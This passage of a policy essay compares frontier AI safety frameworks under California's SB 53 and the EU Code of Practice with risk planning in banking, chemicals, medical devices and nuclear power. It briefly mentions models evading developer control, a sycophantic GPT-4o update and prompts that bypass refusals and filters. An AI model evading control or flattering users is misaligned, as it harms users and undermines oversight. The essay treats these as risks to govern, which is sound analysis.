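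That reading is open to challenge. SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks, and the scaling policy contains protocols of that kind. But the policy uses "catastrophic risk" to mean more extreme dangers than the statute does, such as threats to human existence. No court has ruled on this. Either way, the ban on misleading statements should apply to both documents.

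A company's framework is less directly enforceable under EU law, because the binding duty is in Article 55, not in the framework. A signatory that ignores its own framework weakens its evidence that it complies with Article 55, and the Commission can then ask how else it complies.

Enforcement also depends on someone finding out that a company has broken its commitments. ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger federal rules, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California provides no systematic way to check. It expects enforcement to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions. The objection is sound for California, but Illinois will have auditors check compliance from 2028.

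### Who can reject a bad plan

Regulators can have extensive power over a company's plan, as they do in banking. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the largest US banks must write a resolution plan, often called a living will, which explains how the bank could go through bankruptcy without bringing down other firms. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation review the plans. If they jointly find that a plan is not credible, the bank must correct it by a deadline. If it does not, they can restrict its business or require it to hold more capital. If the plan is still not corrected after two more years, they can order the bank to sell parts of itself.

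The agencies have used these powers. In April 2016 they rejected the plans of five banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo. In December they found that Wells Fargo had still not fixed its plan and barred it from setting up international banking entities or acquiring non-bank subsidiaries. They lifted the restrictions in April 2017, after the bank submitted a better plan.

The Environmental Protection Agency has a milder power over chemical sites. A company sends the agency its risk management plan, which covers a worst-case release and the site's accidents over the past five years. It can operate without waiting for approval. The agency audits some of the plans. If it finds one inadequate, it lists the changes it wants and justifies them by citing industry standards. The company has 90 days to accept the changes or propose others. The agency then makes a final decision, and a company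 that does not revise its plan accordingly breaks the law.

The EU arrangement most resembles the EPA's. The AI Office receives the framework and can question it. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model and, if it finds a serious systemic risk, require safeguards or restrict the model's sale. Neither the Act nor the Code sets out a procedure for rejecting the framework, but the Code requires it to be "state-of-the-art", so the AI Office has grounds to tell a signatory that its framework falls short.

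In California, nobody can send a framework back to its developer, including the Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports and risk summaries. The Attorney General can sue a developer that fails to publish a compliant framework. A framework that left out cybersecurity would presumably not comply, but one that covered it badly probably would.

A regulator with the power to reject plans needs sound grounds for doing so. EPA auditors can point to published engineering standards for tanks and pipes, and bank examiners can check whether a bank has enough cash to last through a bankruptcy. An official reading a safety framework would have few comparable standards. California may have been right not to create a power that its officials couldn't yet use well, but without it, the quality of the frameworks depends almost entirely on the companies.

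### A standard that the company can rewrite

Anthropic's scaling policy is the best-known example of a company changing its own rules. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI, explains that the earlier policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. GovAI notes that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguards. However, Anthropic did turn some future ones, including protection of model weights against very capable attackers, into recommendations for the whole industry.

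Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks all developers should do. It describes the reason as a collective action problem, since the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stops development while others continue, the least careful developers determine how fast the technology advances, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

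In the new version, Anthropic makes two conditional promises to delay. The first applies if Anthropic has developed, or is about to develop, a model that can automate AI research and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, in which case Anthropic will delay until it matches them. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. Neither promise applies if several companies are close together in development and one of them is careless, which seems the most likely case. In other circumstances, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

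Anthropic has replaced the old pledge with Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals that it grades itself on. These give outsiders more to read, but Anthropic describes the Roadmap's goals as "not hard commitments".

Opinion on the change was divided. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by the person who led the rewrite, argues that some of the old requirements were distorting Anthropic's safety work. It concedes that the earlier policy easily gave the impression that the company had bound itself irrevocably, and that the company was responsible for this. Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some concluded safety promises from AI companies are worthless.

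On 10 February, two weeks before the new version took effect, Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the old policy's threshold for automating AI research, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. The rewrite had been under discussion for about a year, and the timing does not prove that the company changed the rule because the rule was about to apply. But readers of the policy cannot be sure, and the same doubt will arise whenever a company relaxes a limit it is approaching.

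Anthropic's argument about competitors has some merit, but every developer can make it. If each points to the others, the standard falls to that of the least careful. The usual remedy is a law that binds all of them equally. Anthropic itself recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their models are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. SB 53 doesn't do this, because each developer still writes its own limits.

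The statute protects frameworks against weakening mainly through publicity. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Wu (2025), in *Anthropic’s Plan to Comply With State AI Law*, quotes Anthropic as saying that under the law companies' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". Companies can still abandon them, however, because nobody has to find the justification convincing. The 30 days also seem to run from the date of the change, so a developer could loosen a threshold, release a model under it the next day and explain the change the following month. If Anthropic's old pause pledge had been part of a framework under SB 53, the company could have dropped it in much the same way as it did, since it published its reasons at the time.

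The rule would have made more difference to two revisions from 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes both as weaker than the texts they replaced and not clearly justified. xAI's February draft framework committed the company to outside testing of its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain emergencies. The final version, in August, said that xAI "may" notify law enforcement and no longer promised outside testing. It also dropped the draft's specific capability thresholds, including cyber thresholds that Grok 4, released in July, had already exceeded. Google DeepMind replaced a measurable threshold, AI research speeding up to about twice its 2020–2024 rate, with "substantially accelerating from historical rates". SB 53 would have required each company to explain its change publicly if the change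 counted as material.

### The case for letting companies change the text

A framework that a company could never change would soon be useless. Anthropic's first policy required a test to show that a model would be safe even if developers scaled it up sixfold. A year later the company admitted that it could not confidently make such predictions with its methods. It also found that testing every three months led its teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. Version 3.4, from July 2026, is the fifth version in under five months. Some of the changes are sensible corrections, such as giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's board, the power to approve the outside experts who review the company's Risk Reports.

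*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report that Ziosi co-wrote, defends the flexible approach on similar grounds. It describes California as trusting companies to design their own controls while the government checks their claims. According to the report, it is still undecided how detailed the frameworks should be. One of the report's writers has since moved to Anthropic, another to California's Office of Emergency Services, and a member of its advisory group to OpenAI. All three organisations have a stake in that decision.

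The state could keep frameworks flexible without letting developers wait until after a change to explain it. It could let a developer tighten its framework at any time but require notice before a weaker rule takes effect, except in emergencies. This would put little extra burden on companies. Anthropic already promises to publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect, with a log of the differences, and its board must approve changes. The Code also requires a log that explains how and why the text has changed. Because it requires the framework to remain state of the art, a plain weakening should be harder to defend.

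### What the published frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues scored the commitments in the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, such as whether the company states how much risk it will accept and whether anyone outside it checks the safeguards. They adapted the criteria from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They scored each criterion from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for an exemplary provision, and gave firm commitments more credit than phrases like "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it.

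Anthropic scored highest at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best provision that any of the twelve had written on each criterion.

| Part of risk management | Median score | Score with the best existing provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
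| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The last column matters most for regulators. Good governance provisions already exist, but most companies have not adopted them. For risk analysis, even the best provisions add up to only 39%, which suggests that nobody yet knows how to do it well. A regulator could reasonably insist on good governance now but would have to wait for good risk analysis. The AI Office could also use the best existing provisions as a rough guide to what "state of the art" means.

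The gaps were widest at the start of the process. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on looking for previously unidentified kinds of risk, and the other three scored no more than 10%. All twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept in terms that an outsider could check. Plans for keeping control of a model that works against its developer mostly described research still to be done. Companies did much better on how they decide whether to go ahead, with ten scoring at least 50%, though they specify who makes that decision more clearly than what would make it wrong.

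The scores measure documents, and a company may do more or less than its documents promise. xAI promised to share test results and then released Grok 4 without the usual report. Companies also get credit for having a threshold, whether or not it is set at a sensible level. Rankings depend heavily on such choices of method. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20% here, while another rating project, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and DeepMind 20%. The study covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, not the 2026 rewrite.

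All six authors worked at SaferAI, an organisation that campaigns for stronger AI risk management, when they did the research. They took the criteria from an earlier paper that one of them, Siméon Campos, had led. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. They disclose this link and publish the reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can check them. Their benchmark, which they call aspirational, pushes the totals down, so comparisons between parts of a framework are more informative than the totals.

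### Does compulsory planning reduce harm?

No one can yet say whether compulsory frameworks make AI safer, because California's duty is less than a year old. Evidence from older planning laws is encouraging, with important qualifications.

In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, Bennear (2007) studied laws in 14 US states, including Massachusetts's Toxics Use Reduction Act, that required factories to plan how to reduce toxic pollution. Using data on about 31,000 plants, she compared the change in reported releases after a state adopted its law with the change at plants in states without one. The laws cut releases by roughly 30%, but the effect lasted only about six years.

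This is strong evidence that compulsory planning can change what firms do. Comparing changes over time removes the effect of many fixed differences between states, although states that passed such laws may also have been putting pressure on polluters in other ways. The plants also reported their own releases, by weight, so a fall in the total does not necessarily mean an equal fall in danger. The effect probably faded because plants found the cheap improvements, such as fixing a leaking valve or wasting less solvent, in their first plans and had fewer left to find in later ones.

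Evidence from food safety is closer to actual harm. Williams and Ebel (2012), in *Foodborne Pathogens and Disease*, studied chicken slaughter after the US Department of Agriculture phased in its HACCP rule between 1996 and 2000. The share of chicken carcasses contaminated with *Salmonella* fell by 56% from 1995 to 2000, but by only another 13% from 2000 to 2007. Williams and Ebel used a model combining the contamination surveys with public-health records to estimate that chicken caused about 190,000 fewer illnesses in 2000 than in 1995 (range 37,000 to 500,000).

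The rule covered the whole country, so the study has no comparison group, and other changes in the industry may explain some of the improvement. Besides requiring plans, the rule set limits on how often *Salmonella* could turn up, and government staff tested carcasses against those limits. The fall in illness is therefore evidence for planning combined with an outside limit, but it provides little evidence about planning alone.

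Both programmes had advantages that frontier AI lacks. A factory can weigh its solvent and a slaughterhouse can swab a carcass, so managers soon learn whether a plan is working. A safety framework aims to prevent catastrophes that may never happen, so a year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that the framework works. Researchers also had thousands of plants to compare, whereas there are only a handful of frontier developers, so a study like Bennear's would be impossible.

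Planning can also pay for itself, since a factory that wastes less solvent buys less of it. Some AI safeguards help sales because business customers want models that are hard to hijack, but delaying a release for several months mostly helps competitors. A planning law will probably get companies to adopt the cheap safeguards. For the expensive ones, the evidence from food safety favours limits set and checked by people outside the company.

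## Identifying hazards in a model with no fixed purpose

A safety framework can only control hazards that its developer has identified. Makers of physical products find hazards by asking what the product is for, who will use it and where. Frontier developers can answer those questions only in part, because their customers decide most of the uses after release. The EU's Code therefore lists a few risks that developers must assess and requires them to search for others. California's SB 53 lists risks but doesn't require developers to look for more.

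### How a device maker finds hazards

Medical-device makers follow ISO 14971, *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019). A manufacturer begins with the device's intended use, as described in its own specifications and instructions. This normally covers the illness, patients, operators and setting. The manufacturer then adds reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is any use, accidental or deliberate, that the manufacturer did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour".

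An infusion pump, for example, feeds medicine into a patient's vein at a set rate. Its manufacturer states that nurses will use it to give painkillers to adults on a hospital ward. It then adds predictable misuse, such as a tired nurse typing 50 instead of 5.0, or a relative pressing the dose button while the patient sleeps. Next it goes through each step of use, from loading the medicine to switching off, and lists what could go wrong, such as the battery running down, air getting into the tube, or one key press registering twice. For each hazard, the manufacturer works out the sequence of events that would lead to the patient being harmed.

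A manufacturer remains responsible for misuse even when the label warns against it. ISO's guidance, republished in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Medical Devices — Guidance on the Application of ISO 14971* (2023), gives the example of a single-use device. If tests show that users understand the warning against reuse but that some will reuse the device anyway, the manufacturer must analyse the risks of reuse and may have to do more than improve the label.

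Device makers also learn from past accidents. The US Food and Drug Administration received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving infusion pumps between 2005 and 2009, so a company designing a new pump has plenty of evidence about how pumps go wrong.

### From medical devices to AI systems

Article 9 of the AI Act applies this method to high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 9*, which gives the consolidated text, requires the provider to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose. The provider must also evaluate the risks of foreseeable misuse and any risks discovered after sale, and consider whether the system is likely to harm children. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 for systems such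 as recruitment software, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The method suits recruitment software quite well. Its provider knows that recruiters will use it on job applications, and can predict that some will reject everyone below a certain score without reading further. The Act's definition of intended purpose, which *Article 9 Risk management system* reproduces, also includes uses described in promotional material, so a provider can't advertise a use and then disclaim it in the manual.

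LexisNexis' *EU AI Act and GPAI* (2025) says the concept of intended purpose "sits awkwardly" with general-purpose AI. If a developer gives a model's intended purpose as "answering questions and carrying out tasks", that covers almost any use, and the list of foreseeable misuses has no obvious end.

The AI Act deals with part of this problem by moving the duty to the business that chooses the purpose. Under Article 25, a business that gives a general-purpose AI system a high-risk purpose becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with the duties of Article 9. ISO 14971 similarly treats a company that changes a device's intended use and sells it under its own name as the manufacturer. This is sensible because a hospital that uses a chatbot to sort emergency patients knows far more about them than the model's developer does. But the hospital can't see how the developer trained the model, and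 no downstream business is responsible for a criminal who uses the model directly. The developer remains responsible for those hazards under Article 55.

### The Code's list and its open search

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* doesn't ask signatories to define one intended use. They must instead explain to the AI Office their assumptions and uncertainties about how people will use the model and build it into other systems. Every signatory must also assess four specified risks (Appendix 1.4):

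- chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks and accidents, including those that a model makes much easier to bring about
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

Measure 2.1 adds an open-ended search for risks. The signatory lists the risks its model might pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, using research, past incidents, near misses, experience with similar models and relevant information from the AI Office. The examples it must draw on include damage to public mental health, privacy, the environment and democratic processes. The signatory then examines the source of each risk, which may be something the model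 can do, a way it tends to behave, or its circumstances, such as its access to tools or its number of users.

Finally, the signatory keeps only the risks that meet the Act's definition of systemic risk. This step is the most likely to exclude slow or diffuse harms. Suppose a developer lists emotional dependence on chatbots as a possible risk. It might affect millions of people, but an older and weaker model with a friendly manner could also cause it. The developer could then argue that the risk is not specific to the most advanced capabilities and remove it from the list.

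For each remaining risk, Measure 2.2 requires "appropriate" scenarios and leaves their number and detail to the signatory. In one scenario (invented here), criminals with little technical training get access to a model through a reseller, use it to find a flaw in software that many hospitals share, and lock the hospitals' records over a holiday weekend. This scenario gives the signatory three things to check: whether the model can find such flaws, whether the reseller's version keeps the safeguards, and whether anyone would notice the criminals' account.

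This resembles the sequence of events in a device maker's analysis, except that nothing in the model has broken. Devices can also be hazardous without a fault. A defibrillator, for example, gives the patient an electric shock when it works exactly as intended, as the Bureau of Indian Standards guidance notes.

Measure 3.2 requires open-ended testing, in which testers explore the model for behaviour that nobody predicted. An April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o shows why this is useful. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their doubts and impulses, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company acknowledged that none of its pre-release tests had tracked this behaviour, although some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off. Under the Code, however, signatories do this testing to understand risks they have already identified. It may reveal a new risk by accident,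 but the main search for new risks takes place under Measure 2.1.

### California's closed list

SB 53 does not require a search beyond its definition of catastrophic risk. Apart from the thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage, the definition requires an incident in which a frontier model does at least one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
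- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or acts without such oversight in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

With a closed list, a company knows exactly what it has to look for, but small differences in wording can exclude serious harms. If the criminals in the hospital scenario direct the model at every stage, it isn't acting without meaningful human oversight, so their attack appears to fall outside California's list no matter how many patients die. The Code covers the attack because its cyber category includes making attackers more capable.

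California's list will also be harder to update than the Code's. The Department of Technology's annual review covers which models and developers the law applies to, not the list of harms. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter recommended reviewing it about every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases.

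### A worst case set by the regulator

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives chemical companies much less freedom to choose their scenarios. A company must assume the release of the largest quantity of a listed chemical that it holds in any one vessel or pipe. For a toxic gas, it must normally assume that everything escapes within ten minutes, in a light wind and stable air that disperse the cloud slowly. It can count passive barriers, such as an enclosure around the tank, but not active safeguards, which need power or a person to operate them. It then calculates how far the gas would remain dangerous and estimates how many people live within that distance. The company must also analyse a more likely accident, for which it can count active safeguards.

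The Code adopts part of this approach. Signatories must compare the model's risk when safeguards are in place with its risk when testers draw out its full capabilities. Their evaluators must have adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, to a version with the fewest safeguards. But neither the Code nor SB 53 prescribes a standard worst case. Two developers can choose different attackers and targets, so a regulator can't compare their results the way the EPA can compare two chlorine tanks.

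A standard worst case would be hard to write for AI because a pathogen made with a model's help could keep spreading, whereas the amount of chlorine in a tank limits the damage from a leak. US environmental law had a similar difficulty. From 1978, federal agencies had to include a worst-case analysis in their environmental studies when they lacked important information and could not reasonably obtain it. The Council on Environmental Quality withdrew that rule in 1986, after complaints that it encouraged endless speculation. The replacement required agencies to consider catastrophic effects, even improbable ones, if credible scientific evidence supported the analysis.

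AI regulators could set reference scenarios on similar terms by specifying the attacker's skill, budget and time. The Code already does this for attacks on a developer's own security, defining a non-state attacker as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation.

### Letting outsiders add to the list

In environmental impact assessment, scoping is when an authority decides which effects a study will cover. For example, when a US federal agency announces an environmental impact statement for a dam, the law requires it to ask for public comment on the likely effects. A person who fishes downstream may know of a spawning ground that the engineers have missed. The agency doesn't have to study every concern in depth, but people can raise concerns before it decides what to study.

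Frontier AI law largely does not require developers to consult the people their models may affect. The Code mentions community consultations and interviews with lay people as ways to gather information, but a signatory can choose other methods. The signatory must consider relevant information from the AI Office but does not have to ask teachers or patients what worries them. SB 53 does not require consultation on the list of risks either.

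The people a frontier model might affect are harder to identify than the people who live near a dam. Developers could still consult organisations that represent some of those affected, such as patient groups, unions and water system operators. Ziosi and colleagues found that methods for involving affected people remain limited or underused, despite evidence that involving them leads to fairer descriptions of the problem.

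### Misuse, boundaries and unknown hazards

Ziosi and colleagues also identify weaknesses in how developers anticipate use and misuse. A frontier model's capabilities depend on the user's instructions and on the tools and software connected to it, and methods for predicting misuse under these conditions are immature. Most organisations don't systematically list misuse scenarios. They class this as a failure to apply accepted practice, so regulators could ask for such lists without waiting for new science.

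Defining a system's boundaries is a harder problem. A hospital chatbot may combine one company's model with another's search tool and a third's patient database. There is no standard way to list these dependencies or to assign responsibility where two components meet. All three companies can therefore miss a hazard that comes from the combination.

Existing techniques are also poor at finding new hazards. In a hazard and operability study, engineers apply words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each part of a design. For an infusion pump, they would consider no flow or too much flow. The technique is harder to use on a general-purpose model, which has no comparable set of parts and settings and can behave differently each time someone connects it to new software. Catalogues of AI risks help, but can give a false sense of completeness. Incident databases depend mostly on voluntary reports,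 so they over-represent events that attracted attention, and they can't include kinds of harm that haven't happened yet.

Company frameworks make these gaps worse by concentrating on what models can do and how they tend to behave. Ziosi and colleagues found that the frameworks pay less systematic attention to deployment. Deployment matters because the same model may be fairly safe in a chat window and dangerous with control of a company's email accounts. The review draws on published literature and does not measure how many serious hazards developers have missed. Its criticism of current practice is unlikely to reflect hostility to the Code, because its first author, Marta Ziosi, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the safety chapter.

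### Whether a short list is a mistake

Critics of short lists argue that companies look hardest for the harms that the law names. If the law lists only sudden disasters, developers may overlook problems that build up slowly or do minor harm to many people. The flattering version of GPT-4o was released in a product with hundreds of millions of users, but its behaviour fell far short of California's definition of catastrophic risk. The medical-device guidance gives the critics some support, since it warns manufacturers that a scenario can matter even if it is neither the most severe nor the most likely.

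The main argument for a short list of risks is that expertise is scarce. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for evaluating most systemic risks, and evaluators must know the subject. A developer that spread its specialists over thirty risks would have less time for the few that could kill thousands of people. There is also more time to correct slow harms, and other laws already cover many of them, including discrimination and breaches of privacy. In their statement, the chairs of the Code's safety chapter also ask the Commission to apply the systemic-risk duties only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

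This is a good argument for spending most of the testing budget on the worst risks, but a much weaker one for not looking for others, because a first search takes far less work than a full evaluation and a company can't know that a harm is minor until it has looked. The Code's combination of compulsory risks and an open search is therefore better than California's closed list. However, the Code gives signatories considerable freedom to discard the risks they find. They must describe their search to the AI Office, but the Code doesn't expressly require them to list the risks they rejected. If it did, officials could check whether a developer had a good reason for dropping a diffuse harm.

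## Estimating how likely and how severe the harm is

Once a developer has listed its hazards, it has to estimate how likely each one is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be. Nuclear engineers and banks have long had methods for this, which work best with good records of past failures. Frontier developers have few such records, so they rely mainly on model tests and expert judgment.

### What the Code requires

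The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out four steps, which a signatory follows for each systemic risk it has identified.

Measure 3.1 covers information that doesn't depend on the particular model, such as incident databases, forecasts, expert interviews and studies of what rival models can do. For attacks on hospitals, a signatory might find out how many criminal groups attempt them and how often they succeed without AI.

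Measure 3.2 covers tests of the model itself, including question sets, practical tasks and red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. It also covers human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help.

Measure 3.3 requires risk modelling, which means tracing how something the model can do might lead to harm. The signatory builds on the scenarios it has already written.

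Under Measure 3.4, the signatory estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate can be a single word such as "moderate" or "critical", a position on a grid (probability unlikely, impact high), or a range of percentages and euros, so a signatory can comply without giving a number.

The Code is stricter about methods, requiring tests, risk models and estimates to be at least "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond best practice. This standard is hard to apply because, according to Ziosi and colleagues, there is no stable scientific consensus on frontier AI risk management. The AI Office will probably have to compare signatories' methods with one another. California's SB 53 prescribes no method for the risk assessments that large developers must summarise.

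### What a test can prove

The tests that Article 55 of the AI Act requires will often be the best evidence officials have about a model, but they are much better at proving that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. A model that writes a working attack on hospital software clearly has that ability, but a model that fails may have it too, because the failure may be due to a poor prompt, a missing tool, too little time, or a refusal that a determined criminal could get around.

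Researchers call this problem under-elicitation. The Code therefore requires testers to be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers in the signatory's scenario. Testers must also give the model the tools that customers are likely to connect to it. If the scenario involves a gang with custom software for directing AI models, typing questions into a chat window would not be an adequate test. The signatory must also pay for engineers to look for software bugs and refusals that make the model seem less capable than it is.

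The Code sets three further conditions for rigorous tests. Internal validity means the result is accurate within the test, which requires a large enough sample, repeated runs and test questions that did not appear in the training data. External validity means the result also holds outside the test. For example, a model that breaks into a practice network may fail against a real one that staff are monitoring. Reproducibility means other researchers can repeat the test and get a consistent result.

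The Model Report, which the signatory sends to the AI Office, must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Random selection prevents the signatory from choosing only flattering examples.

Even a perfect test measures only what a model can do, but the risk also depends on potential attackers and the defences against them. A commentary in AI Frontiers argues that developers may underestimate the risk if they ignore an attacker's motives, and overestimate it if they ignore the obstacles an attacker would face in society. It recommends FAIR, a cybersecurity method that assesses the attacker and the defences separately.

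### Fault trees and event trees

Engineers in nuclear power and the chemical industry use two kinds of diagram to connect a failure to its consequences. A fault tree starts with the accident and works back to its causes. For example, if gas from a water company's chlorine tank can reach nearby houses only when two valves both fail, the engineer multiplies the probabilities of the two failures (1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000 a year). If either failure alone were enough, the engineer would add the two probabilities and subtract the probability that both valves fail.

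An event tree starts with the first failure and works forward. Suppose a cooling pipe breaks in a nuclear reactor. The emergency pumps either start or don't, and the containment building then either holds or leaks. Each path through the tree ends in a different outcome, and multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that outcome.

Multiplying the safeguards' failure probabilities understates the risk if a single cause can defeat several of them. Suppose one in 20 failures of the first valve results from a flood that also disables the second. The chance of a release then rises to about one in 17,000 a year, nearly six times the original estimate. AI safeguards can have the same weakness. A prompt that gets past a model's training to refuse harmful requests may also get past a filter that uses a similar model. Attackers will also search for such prompts deliberately.

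The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, applied both methods to whole power plants. In 1978 a review group praised the approach but found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The Commission said in January 1979 that it no longer considered the study's overall risk figure reliable. Two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant and the reactor lost cooling water. The study had identified small leaks of this kind as an important source of risk, so its analysis of how accidents happen proved more useful than its overall risk figure.

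### A worked estimate for AI misuse

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applies similar arithmetic to cyberattacks. It multiplies the number of attempts by the probability of success and the harm from each success. It does this once for attackers with AI and once for attackers without it, and the difference is the harm that AI adds:

extra harm = (N₁ × P₁ × h₁) − (N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

N is the number of attempts, P the probability of success and h the harm per success. The subscript 1 means with AI, and 0 means without.

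As an example with invented numbers, suppose criminals try to shut down a hospital network 100 times a year, and AI raises their success rate from 0.1% to 0.3%. The expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.1 to 0.3 a year, an increase of 0.2, or one extra attack every five years on average. If each successful attack does €50 million of damage, the expected extra harm is €10 million a year.

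The result depends heavily on the number of attempts, which nobody can count reliably because many failed attacks go unnoticed.

| Invented assumption | Extra attacks a year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 attempts, with or without AI | 0.2 | 5 years |
| 10 attempts, with or without AI | 0.02 | 50 years |
| 1,000 attempts, with or without AI | 2 | 6 months |
| 100 attempts without AI, 200 with it | 0.5 | 2 years |

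If an estimate could be ten times too high or ten times too low, the range of possible values is hundredfold. The last row shows that a model can also add risk by encouraging attacks from people who would not otherwise have tried.

The success rate is just as hard to measure. In a study with 1,000 people in each group, researchers would expect one success without AI and three with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers therefore test easier steps, such as finding a flaw in a program, and use expert judgment to estimate what the results mean for a whole attack.

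Multiplying probability by harm can also hide how severe the worst case is. An average harm of €10 million a year could mean a €50 million attack every five years or a €10 billion disaster once in 1,000 years. The second matters more for a law aimed at catastrophes, so a useful estimate reports probability and severity separately as well as their product.

### A published model of cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applied this kind of calculation to nine types of cyberattack. For each type, it estimated the number of attackers, the attempts each would make in a year, the probability of success and the damage. Many of the researchers work at SaferAI, which also produced the scores of company frameworks.

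To estimate the probability of success, they split each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods. An attacker who fails at any necessary step fails altogether, so they multiplied the probabilities of the steps, each on the assumption that the previous one had succeeded. Where an attacker had a choice of techniques, they used the formula for independent alternatives:

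P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

For example, if a fake email works 30% of the time and a stolen password works 20% of the time, an attacker who tries both has a 44% chance of getting in.

To estimate how AI changes these figures, Murray and colleagues took tasks of increasing difficulty from two public tests of hacking ability, Cybench and BountyBench. They then asked cybersecurity experts how each part of the calculation would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve a given task. Nine of the 43 experts they approached agreed to take part. The experts considered one scenario, a ransomware attack on small and medium-sized businesses, and gave estimates before and after a group discussion. A full set was 50 estimates per expert, each with a range and reasons.

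Because this took so much work, Murray and colleagues also had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented experts and produce many estimates. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the AI systems available in October 2025 than without AI. No single factor explained the increase across all scenarios, and neither weak nor strong attackers consistently benefited more from AI. These findings are tentative, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

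For the ransomware scenario, the human and simulated experts' probability estimates differed by only 6% on average. For quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage, the simulated experts' estimates were often lower, by up to 70%. These differences compounded, so the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times higher. The human experts were not always reliable either. One estimated a third as many attackers with AI as without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline.

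This pattern arises partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while a damage estimate has no upper limit. Even so, the pattern suggests that regulators could improve these estimates by collecting better data on attackers and losses, which model tests don't provide.

### Why experience cannot supply the number

For frequent accidents, a regulator can simply count. Rare ones require an enormous amount of experience. Suppose an event has a probability p of happening in each of n independent trials. The probability that it never happens is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, statisticians set this expression equal to 5%:

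(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small

After 100 trials without an accident, the true accident rate could still be as high as about 3%. Showing with 95% confidence that a system causes fewer than one catastrophe in 5,000 years takes about 15,000 system-years without one, such as 15,000 similar systems running for a year or 1,000 running for 15 years.

Nuclear power reactors have run for a total of about 20,000 reactor-years. The cores of at least five commercial reactors have melted in that time, one each at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. This gives a crude rate of one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, although modern designs may be much safer than the average.

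Frontier AI has too short a track record to show that catastrophes are unlikely. Even if ten similar models had each been on the market for three years (30 model-years) without causing a catastrophe, the annual risk could still be about 10% per model. The actual evidence is weaker, because developers replace their models often and a safe record for one model proves little about a more capable successor.

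A company cannot show that its model is unlikely to help someone build a weapon by pointing to billions of harmless conversations. Nearly all of those conversations involve people with no interest in building one, so they don't test what the model would do for someone who wanted to. They also aren't independent trials, because every copy of a model has the same weaknesses and an attacker who finds one can use it repeatedly.

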